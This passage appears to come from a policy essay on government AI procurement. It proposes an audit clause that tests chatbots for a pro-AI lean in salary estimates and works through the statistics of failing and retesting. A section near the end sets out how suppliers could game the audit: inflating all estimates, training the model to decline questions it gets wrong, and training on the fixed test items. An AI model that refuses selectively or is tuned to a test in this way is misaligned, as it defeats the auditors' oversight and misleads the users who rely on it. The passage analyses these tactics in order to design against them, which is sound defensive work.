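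Neither document mentions careers advice or a lean toward AI, so how they would apply is an inference. The neutrality principle fits badly, because its ban on partisan judgments covers only those a developer builds in on purpose, and enthusiasm for AI is not partisan. The truth-seeking principle fits better, because a question about a salary is a request for factual information, and a model that regularly overestimates pay for one kind of job is inaccurate whether or not anyone intended it. An agency that used such a model to advise job seekers would have a reasonable case under that principle.

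The agency would still lack a way to prove the breach. The guidance sets no common test, sample size or limit, so the agency and the supplier could each produce a test that supported its own position. New York City's hiring law sets a common formula but no limit, and the federal rules set neither.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. That month, the General Services Administration proposed a standard contract clause for AI that included the two principles. No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract because a model violated them.

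### The buyer's power and the buyer's politics

Contracts avoid most of the obstacles that regulators face. A buyer can specify a test, a limit and a remedy, and refuse to buy from a developer that rejects them. It does not have to prove that a lean is a systemic risk, that the lean injured anyone or that the developer was negligent. Private firms, foreign governments and universities can use contracts this way too. California State University, for example, agreed in 2025 to provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students, many of whom presumably ask it about careers.

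The public may benefit too, if the developer corrects the underlying model instead of adding an instruction to the customer's version.

The serious objection is that the buyer decides what counts as neutral. The order's example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". A different administration could keep the same wording but name a different dogma, and a developer that wanted to keep its federal contracts might adjust its model for all its users after each change. The government would then be introducing a lean through a rule meant to remove one. Vague principles make this easier, because an official can complain about almost any answer and a supplier cannot show that it has complied.

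In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about neutrality, but it might make other suppliers hesitate to contest an official's view of what counts as biased.

Defenders of the order can reply that every buyer sets standards for what it buys, and that taxpayers should not have to pay for a model that slants its answers. Some standard is legitimate, but the danger depends on whether it refers to something the buyer does not control. A ban on "dogmas" does not, whereas a limit on errors in salary estimates does, because the supplier can check the estimates against published wages whoever is president.

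### A model clause

A contract could tie a repeated audit to a required response with the following clause, which uses the 3-point limit suggested earlier for an accreditation standard.

1. The buyer will choose an independent auditor at random from an approved list and pay a fixed fee.
2. The auditor will test the product every six months and after any change to the model or its standing instructions. The supplier must report every such change.
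3. The auditor will request salary estimates for matched pairs of AI and non-AI jobs. Half of the pairs will stay the same in every round, and half will come from wage records published since the last round. The auditor will collect enough answers to measure the lean to within 1 percentage point either way, with 95% confidence.
4. The lean is the average percentage error for AI jobs minus the average percentage error for the matched jobs. The product fails if the whole confidence interval is above 3 points or below −3.
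5. After a failure, the supplier must explain the result in writing within 15 working days and provide a corrected version within 60 days. The auditor will test that version once. It passes only if the measured lean is between −3 and 3 points.
6. If the corrected version fails, the buyer may end the contract, and the supplier must pay the cost of moving to another product.
7. The auditor will publish every result, with the supplier's response, within 30 days.

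The rule in point 4 favors the supplier when the result is uncertain. With a margin of 1 point, a product fails the first test only if its measured lean is about 4 points or more. That margin implies a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a product with a true lean of 5 points would fail about 98% of the time, and one with a true lean of 4 points would fail about half the time.

False alarms are possible but manageable. A product whose true lean was exactly 3 points would fail 2.5% of the time. Over ten tests in five years, the chance of at least one failure would be:

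1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22%

Such a failure would cost the supplier an explanation and a retest, and it would lose the contract only if it failed again.

The retest is stricter than the first test because, under the same rule, a supplier could resubmit an unchanged product with a 4-point lean and pass about half the time. With three attempts, it would pass at least once about 88% of the time. Point 5 allows one attempt under the stricter rule, and the unchanged product would pass only about 2% of the time.

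### How a supplier or buyer could game it

The easiest way to game the clause would be to overestimate pay for all jobs equally. A supplier could remove the average lean in the Bar-Ilan study by raising the overestimate for non-AI jobs from 3.51% to the 11.03% found for AI jobs, and the product would then pass despite being less accurate. The clause therefore needs a second limit, for example an average error of no more than 5% in either direction for non-AI jobs.

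A supplier could also train its model to decline salary questions, or only those it tends to get wrong. The auditor should count refusals and fail a product that declines more than, say, 5% of the questions. If the supplier trained the model on the test, its results on the fixed pairs would differ from those on the new ones. The auditor should report both results and, if they differ clearly, apply the limit only to the new pairs.

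A developer could pass the test honestly by connecting the chatbot to official wage tables, which would also help users who ask about pay. But the model might still push students toward AI when they ask what to study. Bo and colleagues found that models could rate humans more favorably yet bet on algorithms, so passing on one kind of question doesn't guarantee passing on another. The auditor should also track how often the product recommends AI in open-ended answers. There is no defensible limit for that figure, so a large change should lead to a written explanation rather than a failing result.

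A supplier might correct the buyer's version but not the public one. The buyer would still get what it paid for. A government that also wanted to protect the public could require the supplier to disclose whether the correction applies to its consumer product, and the auditor could verify the answer with a few thousand questions.

The remedy has to work even when the contract price is very low. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Withholding a tenth of that fee would have cost the supplier ten cents, so point 6 makes the supplier pay for the replacement instead.

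The buyer itself may want to avoid the clause. An agency that has trained thousands of employees on one product could overlook a second failure, and the word "may" in point 6 would allow that. Requiring every buyer to switch would be too rigid, since the alternatives might lean just as much. A better rule would let the agency keep the product if it published its reasons and warned its users about the size and direction of the lean.
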